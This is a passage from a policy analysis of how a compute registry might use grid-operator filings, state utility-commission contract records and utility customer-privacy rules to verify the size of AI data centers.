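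PJM planned to check entries with the distributor and the transmission owner. It also pointed to the Federal Power Act's ban on false statements of material fact in connection with FERC-regulated electricity sales and transmission. The civil penalties exceed $1.5 million per violation per day, which is a reason to trust a registry entry more than an ordinary forecast. But PJM described the ban as covering intentional falsehoods and omissions, so a supplier that passed on a developer's optimistic growth schedule in good faith would probably not have broken it.

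FERC does not regulate retail customers, but PJM argued that it may seek information from them when the information is relevant to services FERC does regulate. As precedent, PJM cited demand response programs, which pay customers to cut their power use. PJM already checks evidence about retail customers before they join these programs, including whether their local regulator allows them to take part.

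### What survived FERC's October order

On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, including the curtailment service and the rules on customers bringing their own new capacity (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FERC found that PJM's proposal to cut power to customers who lack matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

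The registry appears to have survived. *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026) describes a coming change in how the grid tracks and manages huge new users, although regulators blocked the most controversial parts of the plan. PJM had made a split decision easier by agreeing in its filing that some issues could be severed from others. The objection about state jurisdiction is also weaker against a registry, because recording a customer's demand does not involve telling a state whose power to cut first. Still, FERC may have attached conditions, so the reporting duties in the August filing are a guide to the registry, not settled rules.

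Some entries in PJM's registry have lost their main purpose. PJM wanted to know about a customer's own new capacity chiefly to calculate how much of its load would be subject to curtailment. But PJM also expected the registry to help FERC and the states monitor the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a March 2026 White House initiative whose signatories promise to build, bring or buy the generation their projects need. By August, 38 data center companies had joined, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. PJM's registry resembles the proposed compute registry because officials would use power records to check whether companies had kept public promises.

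The Energy Department has also argued for continuous tracking of projects. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), published the day before FERC's order, reported that the department made the argument in a rare filing at FERC. The department wrote that tracking whether a project enters service, shrinks or is canceled could help assign the costs of new generation to the customers responsible. Its interest in tracking does not give it a right to see PJM's entries, and assigning power-plant costs is a different purpose from overseeing AI.

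On November 16, PJM and other grid operators filed new proposals for connecting large loads. PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If FERC approves this, PJM will presumably see more requests at an early stage, including some for projects that never go ahead. The other operators' proposals focused on flexible demand, customers' own capacity and cost transparency.

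### Whom PJM may tell

The August filing places the registry under section 18.17 of the Operating Agreement, PJM's general confidentiality rule. Under that rule, PJM protects information that the company supplying it has marked as confidential or that PJM's own procedures classify as confidential. A utility could therefore protect a campus's peak load by marking it, even if the figure is not CEII. Most utilities would probably mark everything that identifies a customer.

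PJM can publish combined figures that do not reveal any one company's confidential data. The American Public Power Association described a plan to publish information on the location and load requirements of large loads, subject to confidentiality, but the filing provides only for aggregate data, grouped by distributor area where possible. In an area with one large campus, the total could reveal that campus's demand, so PJM might have to withhold it or combine it with a neighboring area's.

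PJM also expected to give each load a random identifier. A power-plant owner could enter the identifier to link its plant to a customer, and PJM could publish some information without naming the customer. Distributors would see their own entries, and PJM would set out the details of access in its manuals. A compute registry that received only the identifiers could count large loads, but it could not match them to operators without PJM's key to the identifiers.

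FERC can get the confidential entries most easily. Under section 18.17, PJM must provide confidential information when FERC or its staff request it, whether or not they are conducting an investigation. Members cannot veto the transfer. PJM can ask FERC to keep the information nonpublic, and must alert the affected members if FERC later decides to release it or asks for comments on releasing it.

State commissions have to take more steps. A commission must first qualify as an "authorized commission", and the people who will handle the data sign nondisclosure agreements. PJM notifies the affected member of a request, and the member can object. An unresolved objection can go to FERC. The August filing lists authorized commissions among the possible recipients of registry data, along with transmission owners, distributors, load-serving entities and PJM's independent market monitor.

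Section 18.17 also requires PJM to answer requests from one federal agency besides FERC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets and has an interest in electricity trading. That exception does not cover the Commerce Department or the Energy Department, which are likelier to run a compute registry. The August filing allows "other entities" to receive registry data, but only in line with section 18.17, so it does not create a separate exception for them.

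Such an agency would have to rely on the rule for compelled disclosure. PJM may release confidential information when a law or legal proceeding requires it, but must first notify the affected member, which can contest the demand at its own expense. A statute ordering grid operators to report large loads to the compute registry would satisfy this rule, but if the registry only asked for the data, PJM would need the consent of the companies that supplied it.

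The notice goes to an affected member, which may not be the data center. PJM acknowledges that some customers in the registry may not be members. In that case the utility would learn that an agency wanted the campus's figures, and the data center might learn of it only if the utility passed the notice on. A careful compute registry would notify the customer directly, particularly if it expected to use the data against that customer.

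The registry could ask FERC for a copy instead. That would avoid a dispute with PJM, but a peak-load figure is probably not CEII, so FERC would need another basis for sharing it.

The filing describes purposes for the registry that "include" curtailment, so PJM has some freedom to use the data for planning and emergencies as well. Not every recipient has the same freedom, because the nondisclosure agreement that a state official signs can limit the official to using the data for the purpose of the request.

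### Texas and ERCOT

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, answers mainly to the Public Utility Commission of Texas rather than to FERC. Section 1.3 of ERCOT's protocols, its equivalent of a tariff, governs "Protected Information". It lists protected categories, so protection depends less on a company's markings than it does at PJM. One category is metered demand and energy data that identifies a specific customer. A campus's meter readings therefore qualify even if nobody has marked them confidential.

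ERCOT can disclose protected information to government officials when a law, regulation or order requires it, normally after notifying the company that supplied the information. The state commission oversees ERCOT and can obtain its records. A federal registry without authority over ERCOT would need a legal demand to obtain them, much as it would at PJM. ERCOT's protocols protect customer data, which limits what ERCOT can share voluntarily, but they cannot override a valid federal statute.

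Texas has also required customers to disclose more about their plans. Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, directs the state commission to write connection standards for new large loads in ERCOT's territory. The default threshold is 75 megawatts at a single site, which the commission may lower. Under the standards, a customer must tell its utility whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. A developer might request 300 megawatts at each of three sites and build at only one, and the disclosure helps planners avoid counting such a project more than once. A compute registry could use it for the same purpose.

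The customer must also disclose its on-site backup generation. In an emergency, ERCOT can use this information to call for large sites with enough backup to switch to it or reduce their demand from the grid. The state commission and ERCOT can access information that utilities collect under the standards. Customer-specific or competitively sensitive information that they obtain this way is confidential and exempt from the state's open-records law. The text of the exemption does not give a federal agency access.

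An earlier Texas rule more closely resembles a compute registry. A 2023 law required large cryptocurrency mines in ERCOT's territory to register with the state commission, which adopted the implementing rule in November 2024. The rule applies to mines that have a total load above 75 megawatts and can interrupt at least 10 percent of their peak demand. Operators must report each mine's location, ownership and demand, and renew the registration every year. Operators who fail to register can face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation per day.

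These are nearly the same facts a compute registry would collect. The operator reports them directly to a government body, so Texas did not need to infer the owner from a utility bill. The state can withhold sensitive material under exceptions to its open-records law, including one for trade secrets and certain commercial information.

The rule is a limited precedent for an AI registry. It covers cryptocurrency mines, not AI data centers, and requires information about electricity rather than the number or performance of chips. Texas also had a specific operational reason to identify mines, because they are unusually good at switching off when power is scarce. An AI registry would need a different justification, especially if its main purpose were to find out what the machines computed.

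### Registration by the reliability corporation

NERC may soon deal with data centers directly. In July 2026, FERC directed it to develop criteria for registering them and to propose reliability standards for them by the end of the year, according to *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability* (Marshall and Tamborrino, 2026). Registration makes a company answerable for the standards. FERC's order calls the new category "computational load entities". NERC planned to publish a second draft of the criteria on August 19. Both the criteria and the standards need FERC's approval before they become binding.

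NERC publishes the names of the companies on its compliance registry, along with the functions each performs. If it treats computing loads the same way, anyone will be able to see which companies it regards as responsible for the largest ones. This could help a compute registry find an operator that had failed to declare a site. The list might not show the site's megawatts, though, and the registered company might be a landlord rather than the owner of the chips.

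Until registration takes effect, NERC has to work through the grid companies it already regulates. Its May 2026 alert on computing loads was a Level 3 alert, the category NERC uses for "essential actions". These actions are not reliability standards, so declining to take them does not in itself violate one, but NERC's rules require recipients to report how they have responded. Their answers can show whether a utility collects detailed models or measurements from data centers, so a compute registry could use them to find better records that NERC itself may not have.

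Section 1500 of NERC's Rules of Procedure protects confidential information that companies submit, including proprietary business information and CEII. The Federal Power Act gives FERC a right to reliability information. When FERC requests confidential material, NERC normally tells the company that submitted it and preserves the confidentiality markings. The rules have similar provisions for the authorities that oversee grid reliability in Canada and Mexico, but not for every US federal agency.

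Another agency can apply for access but must show that it needs the information. NERC notifies the company that submitted the material and considers its comments before deciding whether to release anything confidential, and a successful applicant must agree to protect what it receives. If Congress had instructed a compute registry to verify operators' declarations, the registry could reasonably argue that it needed a figure such as a campus's peak demand. It would find it harder to justify needing a detailed model of how the campus responds to a voltage dip, since such a model is of little use for estimating how many chips are inside.

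## What do state commissions keep confidential in data-center power contracts?

PJM's registry would collect some terms of a data center's power contract, but the contract itself usually goes to the state commission. Commissioners and their staff can read all of it, while the public gets a redacted copy. Commissions are most willing to hide prices, and some also let utilities hide the megawatts, the length of the contract or the company behind the project. A compute registry would not need the price, but it would need the megawatts and the company's name, which commission rules give outside agencies few ways to get.

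### From filing to challenge

A utility that needs approval for a contract opens a case, called a docket, and files at least two versions of the contract, one complete and one redacted. The utility initially decides what to redact, usually claiming that a passage is a trade secret or otherwise commercially sensitive. In an ordinary Utah case, it puts the sensitive material on yellow pages, highlights it and prints a warning on each page, according to the Utah Administrative Code's *Identification of Information Claimed to Be Confidential or Highly Confidential*. Like a CEII label on a FERC filing, these markings show only that the company claims the material is confidential.

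Commissions differ in how they check confidentiality claims. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission reviews every request and decides what the public may see under the state's Government Data Practices Act. In Utah, a party can file a motion to challenge a confidentiality marking, and the commission can examine the disputed pages in a closed (*in camera*) hearing.

Parties to a docket often see more than the public does. Consumer groups, large customers and environmental organizations can ask to join a case as intervenors. Commissions commonly let intervenors read sealed material if they sign an NDA or accept a protective order, which is a commission order that sets who may read the evidence and how they may use it. In Georgia, intervenors can sign NDAs to read what Georgia Power calls trade secrets, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power can keep some financial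 details hidden from public, PSC rules* (2025), but several complained that they still could not discuss essential topics in public. They asked the commission to release, among other things, how much data centers and other large loads contributed to the utility's demand forecasts, but the commission let the company keep some details hidden.

Some commissions sort sealed material into tiers, each open to fewer readers than the last, so an intervenor may qualify for one tier but not the next. The Utah Public Service Commission's docket index for *Application of Rocky Mountain Power for Approval of a Large-Load Service Contract* (2026) lists the same witness's testimony in redacted, confidential and highly confidential versions.

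When someone challenges a tier, the outcome depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If the utility has it, the passage becomes public unless the utility can show that disclosure would hurt it. Otherwise, the challenger must show a good reason to unseal the passage, which is hard to do without having read it.

### The Utah case

Utah's rules are unusually detailed. The Utah Code's *Large-Scale Electric Service Requirements* (2025) covers customers that request at least 100 megawatts of new service within five years. The utility must file the contract with the commission within 15 business days of signing it. The contract must state the capacity, connection points, length of service and any backup power arrangements, which is much of the information a registry would need.

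The commission may review only whether the contract complies with the law, whether the new customer pays the costs it causes, and whether existing customers are spared those costs. It has 60 days to decide.

Rocky Mountain Power, part of the utility PacifiCorp, signed such a contract on January 20, 2026, and filed it on February 10 in docket 26-035-05. The Utah Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Settlement and Denying Motion for Access to Materials* (2026) describes more than 100 megawatts of firm service to an unnamed customer. The customer pays a fixed "reservation charge" and an "energy charge" that varies with its use. Rocky Mountain Power marked the amount of the reservation charge and the formula for the energy charge "regulator access only".

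The Utah Public Service Commission had proposed that new tier in October 2025, in its *Notice of Substantive Change* (2025), and put it into effect on January 1. Only the commission, the state's Division of Public Utilities, the state's Office of Consumer Services, and their lawyers, staff and consultants may read material in this tier. Intervenors may not, even if they have signed the NDA that gives access to the ordinary tiers.

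A challenger can propose a different safeguard, such as access under an NDA. The company must then prove that the challenger's access could put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the rule presumes that credit terms, pricing terms and the commercial terms that implement them belong in the sealed tier, and the challenger has to overcome that presumption.

On March 10, the Utah Association of Energy Users, which represents industrial customers, asked to see the sealed testimony. It wanted to check that its members would not end up subsidizing the new customer, but it did not oppose the contract. In its motion, the group argued that it could not test Rocky Mountain Power's claims because the utility had sealed the explanation of both charges and the calculations showing that they covered the cost of service (Utah Association of Energy Users, 2026). The group offered to limit access to its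 lawyer and one expert witness, both of whom had already signed the commission's NDA.

Rocky Mountain Power (2026) objected three days later. It argued that even if an NDA stopped an expert from repeating the price, the expert would still remember it. The association's members might include future large loads, and the same expert could advise one of them in its own negotiations without breaching the NDA. The utility also argued that the price was irrelevant because existing customers would receive credits at least equal to the cost of serving the new customer, so an auditor should examine the credits. It added that the regulators could see everything anyway.

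It also quoted comments the association had made while the commission was writing the rule. The association was then trying to keep Rocky Mountain Power from reading contracts between customers and rival suppliers, and had argued that nobody able to exploit the commercial terms of these contracts should see them.

At the hearing on March 17, the utility argued that someone could combine the sealed pieces with other information to work out the price. For example, if a hypothetical campus draws a steady 200 megawatts for ten years, it uses 17.52 million megawatt-hours. If the utility expects to collect $1.05 billion from it, dividing the revenue by the energy gives a price of about $60 per megawatt-hour. The calculation requires the revenue, the load and the length of the contract, which helps explain why Rocky Mountain Power sealed the contract's length as a term that implements the price.

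The commission refused access because it found that the presumption applied and that the association had not shown a "clear and convincing need" to read the material. The proposed rule makes the presumption rebuttable but does not include this test, so the commission arguably asked for more than its rule requires.

Timing was the other reason. The association filed its motion a week before the hearing and did not ask for a faster ruling. The commission considered the motion moot as a practical matter, because the 60-day limit left no time to postpone the hearing. The hearing took place on day 35, so some time remained, but probably not enough for a closed hearing, a ruling and new testimony. The commission issued the full order on April 10, one day before the deadline.

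The commission added that its refusal should not serve as a precedent. The association had taken no position on the contract and said it was mainly worried about access in future cases. The commission advised challengers to file early so it could hold a closed hearing on particular passages. An earlier motion might therefore succeed, and the commission has not decided whether giving one expert access under an NDA is too risky.

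The presumption doesn't cover load size. Under a second presumption in the proposed rule, when a customer contracts with a supplier other than the local utility, the utility may see the size and location of the load and the length of the contract. This suggests that the commission regarded these details as planning information, though it gives the public no right to them. It also makes it harder to treat the length of a contract as a pricing secret.

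Rocky Mountain Power's account of the disputed passages mentions the charges, the expected revenue, the length of the contract and the customer's share of the cost of shared facilities, but not the number of megawatts. The commission's public order, however, says only "more than 100 MW". A utility could claim ordinary confidentiality for the exact number, or use the argument about combining pieces to put it in the sealed tier. That argument would be weak if the revenue were already secret, because nobody could divide revenue by megawatts without it. Utah law supports keeping the revenue secret, since in rate cases a utility does not have to disclose publicly how much it gets from a particular large customer.

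The Utah settlement also created a record that could be more useful to a registry than the contract. To protect other customers, Rocky Mountain Power must calculate an hourly credit based on the new customer's actual energy use and the market price of power. The company has promised to let the commission audit its accounting records. The commission can therefore check the customer's measured hourly consumption, although it may not keep a copy of the readings.

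Some campuses will not appear in these files. Utah law also lets a large customer buy power from a private plant with no connection to the grid. Such a system is exempt from regulation as a public utility, and the customer doesn't have to send the local utility a service request.

### Minnesota, Wisconsin and Alabama

In Minnesota, load estimates may qualify as trade secrets. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission also lists construction costs, construction timelines and nonstandard rates as examples. The timelines matter to a registry because they indicate when a cluster could start running.

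The customer's name is public in the two Minnesota contracts that the commission listed in mid-2026. Harmony Group, LLC, signed with Minnesota Power for a site in Hermantown, and Echo Zone, LLC, signed with Xcel Energy for one in Pine Island. The commission identifies both as Google subsidiaries. A registry could identify the operator from the commission's website but would need the sealed version of the contract to learn how much power the operator had reserved.

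Wisconsin began 2026 with more secrecy than Minnesota but then required more disclosure. In April 2025, Alliant Energy applied for approval of a contract to serve a data center in Beaver Dam. Power Wisconsin Forward, a coalition of advocacy groups, said in *Applauds Public Service Commission requiring transparency* (2026) that the public version concealed the amount of energy, the customer's name, the contract's length and details of the charges. People widely assumed that the customer was Meta. By the coalition's count, 86 percent of speakers at a February 24 hearing raised concerns about the redactions.

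That month, the administrative law judge at the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin ordered Alliant to refile with fewer redactions, and the commission extended the comment deadline from March 3 to March 9. Power Wisconsin Forward welcomed the order but considered six extra days too few to study the new material. On May 7, the commission approved modified terms of the deal, raising the charge the customer must pay if it leaves early. It also told Alliant to write a standard tariff for future data centers, so that they would not each negotiate a confidential contract.

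The commission had already approved such a tariff for another utility, We Energies. The commission lowered the tariff's threshold from 500 megawatts to 100, set a minimum term of 15 years, and required more reporting on the utility's agreements with its largest customers (Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff*, 2026). Tariffs are public, so anyone can read the terms that apply to every customer above the threshold.

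Microsoft signed a contract under this tariff on July 16 for its Mount Pleasant data center. The customer and the 15-year term are public, as is a clause that was left in by mistake. *Mount Pleasant data center contract retains power plant provision struck down* (Kiefer, 2026) reports that the clause requires new power plants for the data center to be in eastern Wisconsin or Michigan's Upper Peninsula, a restriction the commission had struck down in May. Microsoft had pointed out errors in June, but the commission declined to reopen the case. We Energies says it will follow the commission's order instead of the contract. Because the clause was public, a consumer group could ask why the utility had sent out an outdated version, which no outsider could have done with a sealed contract.

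Alabama Power is the most secretive of these utilities. Between June and August 2026, it filed at least three data-center contracts and redacted the capacity, price, length and minimum bill in each, according to *Alabama Power promises data center protections* (2026) by the Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities. The contracts name the local companies that signed them but not their parent companies. Using other public sources, the institute traced Dotier, LLC to Meta and Alabama ADC Holdings, LLC to the cloud company Nebius, but it could not identify the parent of the third, Woostor, LLC.

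Alabama Power defends the redactions in *How are data center agreements reviewed* by saying that the commissioners, their staff and the state attorney general's office all receive the complete agreement. The company negotiates each contract separately, and it argues that publishing a site's construction plans, price or contract length would weaken its position in the next negotiation and the customer's position with other utilities.

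Alabama's lawmakers and commissioners changed the process in 2026 but left much of the secrecy in place. The Alabama Legislature's *Senate Bill 270* (2026) became law as Act 610 and took effect on October 1. It requires the commission to determine that contracts for data centers of 150 megawatts or more are expected to cover the costs the data centers cause and benefit other customers. New commission rules followed that month. Pillion's *Alabama Sets Stricter Data Center Rules. But There's a Loophole* (2026) reports that the rules require more public disclosure but still let large projects through without a vote. Critics accepted that the rules were an improvement, but Pillion's *Alabama's New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark* (2026) quotes one trade-association representative as saying "the numbers that matter most are still secret".

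The table compares what the public could see in each case. The Alabama row describes the contracts filed before the October rules.

| Contract | Customer name | Megawatts | Price | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah: Rocky Mountain Power | Not given in the order | Only "more than 100" in the order | Hidden, regulators only | Hidden, regulators only |
| Minnesota: contracts with Google subsidiaries | Public | May be hidden | May be hidden if it differs from standard rates | Not among the commission's examples of hidden items |
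| Wisconsin: Alliant, Beaver Dam, before refiling | Hidden | Energy amount hidden | Details hidden | Hidden |
| Wisconsin: We Energies and Microsoft | Public | At least 100 under the tariff | Rate rules in a public tariff | Public, 15 years |
| Alabama: three contracts filed in 2026 | Local company public, parent withheld | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

### Bargaining, expansion plans and hidden subsidies

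The bargaining argument is that a developer will be reluctant to pay $65 per megawatt-hour if it knows the last one paid $60. Alabama Power extends this argument to clauses that protect other customers, such as a long contract term or a high minimum bill, because a developer could refuse anything stricter than the last developer accepted.

But a utility can avoid much of this bargaining by publishing the same minimum terms for everyone. Under its published rates, AEP Ohio bills a large data center for at least 85 percent of its capacity, for up to 12 years. Indiana Michigan Power publishes a 12-year minimum term and an 80 percent minimum bill, which came out of a 2024 settlement with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to the Energy and Policy Institute. So at least some of the biggest customers can accept public terms. The drawback is that the utility cannot quietly ask for more from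 a customer that is riskier or more expensive to serve.

Rocky Mountain Power also justified secrecy by saying that it competes with other suppliers for large loads, which is partly true. Utah's law lets a customer on the grid sign with another supplier only if the utility misses a deadline or the two sides fail to agree within 90 days, though a customer willing to leave the grid can negotiate freely. A rival that knew the utility's formula could slightly undercut its price. But the association of industrial customers was not a rival, so the utility had to rely on the less direct risk that the association's expert would later advise someone else.

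Data centers have their own interest in secrecy. If a contract rises from 60 megawatts to 300 over five years, competitors can infer how fast the customer plans to build and roughly how much computing equipment it could run. Of the commercial arguments for confidentiality, this one matters most to a compute registry, which would want the same schedule.

Companies disclose some of this information when it benefits them. The Energy and Policy Institute notes that Nebius announced the size of its 310-megawatt site in Finland, and that a Birmingham television station had reported the size of the Nebius project in Alabama as 300 megawatts while the contract's capacity remained redacted. Southern Company, Alabama Power's parent, told investors that the utility had about 4,000 megawatts of data-center load under contract. These disclosures weaken the case for hiding the final size of a publicly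 known site more than the case for hiding its year-by-year schedule, which neither a news report nor a company total reveals.

Critics worry most about cost shifting, in which a utility charges a data center too little and recovers the difference from its other customers. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School made this case in a March 2025 paper, *Extracting Profits from the Public*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited the paper in a letter to argue that households have paid for the growth in demand through higher bills, and that technology companies have lobbied to spread their costs among other customers.

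An example from Alabama shows why outsiders want to read the contracts. Southern Company's chief financial officer estimated that serving each gigawatt of data-center demand takes about $2 billion in new investment, so a 300-megawatt campus would require about $600 million. Alabama Power told its commission that its contracts bill a customer for at least 80 percent of the capacity it reserves. A customer that reserved 300 megawatts but used only 150 would pay for 240. The public copy omits the price per megawatt and the number of years, which outsiders would need to determine whether those payments cover the $600 million.

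Alabama Power itself argued that a minimum bill or a contract length means little without the price, since customers may do as well from a 15-year contract as from a 20-year one if the utility adjusts the price. The Energy and Policy Institute replied that nobody can then judge these protections without seeing the price, which Alabama Power refuses to publish. The institute seems right, because customers who see only the minimum bill cannot check for a subsidy.

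The better defense of secrecy is that regulators can check the sealed terms on the public's behalf. In Utah, the consumer office and the Division of Public Utilities read the sealed pages and told the commission that other customers would not be harmed. They then negotiated a settlement that specified which costs Rocky Mountain Power must keep out of other customers' rates. The association of industrial customers still doubted the accounting but presented no evidence of a subsidy. It was not allowed to read the sealed pages, so it could not have looked for evidence there.

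This defense depends on regulators reviewing the contracts properly. Alabama's commission has let its staff approve such contracts without a vote under a 1996 order, which the attorney general's office considers invalid, according to News From The States' *Alabama Attorney General’s Office wants public PSC vote on data center contracts* (2026). That office can challenge a utility's rates, but neither the current attorney general nor his recent predecessors have done so. Secrecy is riskier in such a state because it keeps outsiders from making up for a weak review.

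Unlike these critics, a compute registry would not need the price, credit terms or revenue, which utilities have the strongest reasons to hide. A registry that collected only the customer, location and contracted capacity by year would avoid most of the bargaining argument. It would still have to protect the customer's expansion plans, which it could do by keeping the figures from the public.

### Can an outside agency see the sealed version?

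Utah's list of people who may read "regulator access only" material excludes all federal agencies, as well as state agencies that have no role in utility cases. The commission created this tier by rule, so it could presumably add a registry to the list by amending the rule. Until it does, an excluded agency would have to look for another way to get the material.

A statute is the most promising way for the registry to obtain these contracts. The Utah Administrative Code's *Treatment of Confidential and Highly Confidential Information* lets a person who receives confidential material use or disclose it outside the case only "as required by law". That person must first notify the company that supplied the material, by telephone and in writing, and cooperate with it in seeking a protective order. The large-load rule applies the same treatment to the regulator-only tier. A law requiring disclosure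 of the contracts might therefore meet this test, while merely permitting the registry to ask for them would not be enough. However, the Constitution limits what Congress can order a state agency to do.

It is somewhat unclear how the rule applies to the commission's own copy. It covers a "person" who receives the material, a term that plausibly includes the commission but was probably chosen with intervenors in mind. An agency might avoid the question by demanding the contract from the utility, which could hardly claim that it received its own document through a commission case.

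State open-records law gives a registry another, limited way to seek contract data. A company's confidential marking does not determine whether Utah's records law protects a document, according to the Utah Administrative Code's *Commission Compliance with the Utah Government Records Access and Management Act* (2017). If someone requests the document, the company and the commission have to work out how to classify it. A registry could request only the contracted capacity and argue that one number is not a trade secret. If it won, however, the number might also become public, which would defeat the purpose of a confidential registry and give data centers a reason to fight every request.

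A state commission can let more people read unredacted contracts without a new law, at least when the utility cooperates. In July 2026, Alabama's commission asked Alabama Power to send the attorney general's office the same unredacted contracts that the commission receives, and the company agreed. The Alabama Public Service Commission's *Generic Proceeding to Establish a Process for Consideration of Contracts* had proposed only that the office receive notice when the utility submits a contract. But the attorney general's office is a state body with an established role in utility rates. A utility would have less reason to share contracts with a federal registry that might use them to penalize the utility's customers.

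To join a case as an intervenor, the registry would have to persuade the commission in each docket that it had a stake in the outcome. Wanting to know the size of the cluster may not count as a stake when the commission is only deciding who pays for the power. In Utah, the registry would have at most 60 days, and even as an intervenor it could not read the regulator-only pages.

Under Utah's rule, even an intervenor with full access to a contract may use the confidential material, and any notes it makes, only in the case in which it obtained the material. A registry official who read a capacity of 300 megawatts in a sealed contract could not compare it with the operator's declaration unless another law required that use. If the official learned from the contract that the declaration was false, they would have to find the evidence elsewhere.

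A federal body can also request information from state commissions without a subpoena, as the Senate subcommittee did in a letter dated March 31, 2026. The letter, signed by the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, went to the Alabama and Arizona commissions, among others. He asked how many confidentiality requests they had received about data centers and who had made them. He also asked for copies of the requests, but not for the sealed contracts. A list of the companies that had requested confidentiality could still help a registry decide where to start looking for large sites.

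## Do privacy rules for utility customers protect a data center's meter and billing data?

A power contract shows the most a data center may draw, but only the meter shows how much it actually uses. State privacy rules limit what a utility may do with those readings. Legislators wrote them mostly with households in mind, because a smart meter can reveal when people sleep or leave the house, but California's rules also cover companies. Under those rules, a utility can't give a data center's readings to anyone who asks, but it can disclose them when a law requires it, so a compute registry with a clear legal mandate could probably get the data. The Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches probably protect a data center less than these rules do.

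### Whose data California protects

Section 8380 of California's Public Utilities Code bars investor-owned electricity and gas companies from sharing a customer's consumption data with a third party unless the customer consents or an exception applies. They may not sell the data at all. The current text, which the legal website Counsel Stack reproduces, defines consumption data as usage information from "advanced metering infrastructure", meaning smart meters and the network that reads them. The definition includes monthly figures from a particular meter, along with the customer's name, account number and address.

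That definition isn't limited to households. An earlier version, reproduced in Public.Law's *CA Pub Util Code Section 8380*, used "residence" where the current one uses "address", which gave some support to the view that the law covered only homes. Section 8381, the parallel law for publicly owned utilities, still uses "residence", as Counsel Stack shows. Section 8381 matters here because Santa Clara, which has dozens of data centers, owns its electric utility. But "residence" appears only in a list of details that count as consumption data, and the ban protects any "customer", so section 8381 probably covers companies too.

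The California Public Utilities Commission's privacy rules clearly extend to non-residential customers of the utilities it regulates. The rules, adopted in 2011, protect "covered information". The commission's *Decision Adopting Rules to Provide Access to Energy Usage and Usage-Related Data* (2014) repeats the definition of that term, which expressly includes smart-meter data that could identify a "non-residential customer". Another commission decision extended the rules to customers of community choice aggregators, which are local programs that buy power for an area while the utility continues to deliver it and read the meters. A data center therefore keeps its protection if it switches to one of these programs.

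Some of a data center's records may still fall outside the rules. Utilities often measure very large customers with dedicated high-voltage meters, and it is unclear whether those meters count as the "advanced metering infrastructure" mentioned in both definitions. Contracted capacity is not usage data, so whether it stays confidential depends on how the commission treats the contract.

### Consent, legal demands and penalties

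The simplest way around section 8380 is for the operator to authorize its utility to send the readings to a registry. An electronic signature is legally valid, but an operator that has understated its size is unlikely to sign.

California law lets a utility disclose data without the customer's consent if state law, federal law or a commission order requires or permits it, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Immigration authorities, however, need a court-ordered subpoena or a judicial warrant. The legislature required a court's involvement only for these authorities, which suggests that a compute registry could rely on an ordinary statute.

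The commission's 2011 rules apply the same idea by separating primary purposes from secondary ones. In a summary of the proposed rules, the Future of Privacy Forum (2021), a think tank, lists grid operations, energy-efficiency programs and services required by law among the primary purposes. Any other purpose is secondary, and a utility generally needs the customer's consent to share data for it.

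In the proceeding that led to the 2014 decision, the California Energy Commission, the state's energy planning agency, wanted data on individual buildings. San Diego Gas & Electric replied that this was a secondary purpose and that section 8380 required consent. The state's Office of Ratepayer Advocates, which represents consumers, wanted utilities to refuse agencies' requests unless a law required the release. The California Public Utilities Commission gave agencies more access than the utility or the ratepayer office wanted. It ordered utilities to provide data to state and federal agencies that need it "to perform express or implied statutory duties". The agency must submit a standard request, and the utility must inform the Public Utilities Commission before releasing the data.

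This order would help a federal registry considerably, because in California an agency could rely on a law that only gave it the job of checking declarations, while at PJM most agencies need a law that compels disclosure. The order also leaves limits on later use to the privacy laws that govern the receiving agency. A registry would therefore be freer to use these readings than a sealed contract in Utah, which a reader may use only in the case where they obtained it.

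The agency still needs a statutory duty, and cities that lacked one had less success getting data. Local governments asked the commission to treat their climate plans and building-efficiency ordinances as primary purposes. The commission refused to give them data on identifiable customers unless they could show that state or federal law required it. It found that they had not shown this for programs comparing buildings' energy use. An agency that set up a registry without a registry law would be in a similar position and would have to find an implied duty in its general powers.

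Section 8380 contains no penalty of its own, but section 2107 of the same code lets the commission fine a utility $500 to $100,000 per offense for violating commission orders, including the privacy rules. Because the utility would pay the fine, its lawyers have a reason to refuse a doubtful request even if they would like to help. The rules reduce this risk somewhat, because they do not hold a utility liable for what a recipient later reveals if the commission ordered the utility to provide the data.

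### Texas and Illinois

Texas protects the same information by making it the customer's property under section 39.107 of the Texas Utilities Code. The section covers meter data, including past load and the figures used to calculate charges, and does not distinguish between households and companies. A data center can therefore decide who gets its readings in ordinary business, but owning them does not exempt them from a valid legal demand, such as a subpoena.

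The Illinois constitution protects people against "invasions of privacy" as well as unreasonable searches, but some of the practical protection is local. The city-owned utility in Naperville, near Chicago, has promised not to give customer data to third parties, including the police, without a warrant or court order. That is stricter than California's rules, which make an exception for disclosures that the law permits. A city's promise could not override a valid federal reporting law, but it would give the utility good reason to refuse a registry that had no legal power to require the data.

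### Why totals leave out a 300-megawatt campus

Utilities can publish combined usage figures without anyone's consent if readers cannot work out an individual customer's share. California's usual test is the "15/15 rule", which the commission adopted in 1997 when it opened the retail power market to competition. A group must contain at least 15 customers, and none of them may account for more than 15 percent of the total.

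Since 2014, the commission has required utilities to post monthly totals, averages and the number of customers for each zip code, separately for each class of customer. Business classes have to pass the 15/15 test. A residential zip code only needs 100 customers, with no limit on any one customer's share. The percentage limit in these postings therefore protects large businesses, even though the privacy rules grew out of concern for households.

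Suppose the 300-megawatt campus is one of 40 industrial customers in a zip code, and the other 39 together draw an average of 60 megawatts. The group easily has enough members, but if the campus runs steadily, it uses 300 of the 360 megawatts, or 83 percent. That share is too large for the utility to publish the total, because anyone could subtract a rough guess for the other 39 and know the campus's demand fairly accurately.

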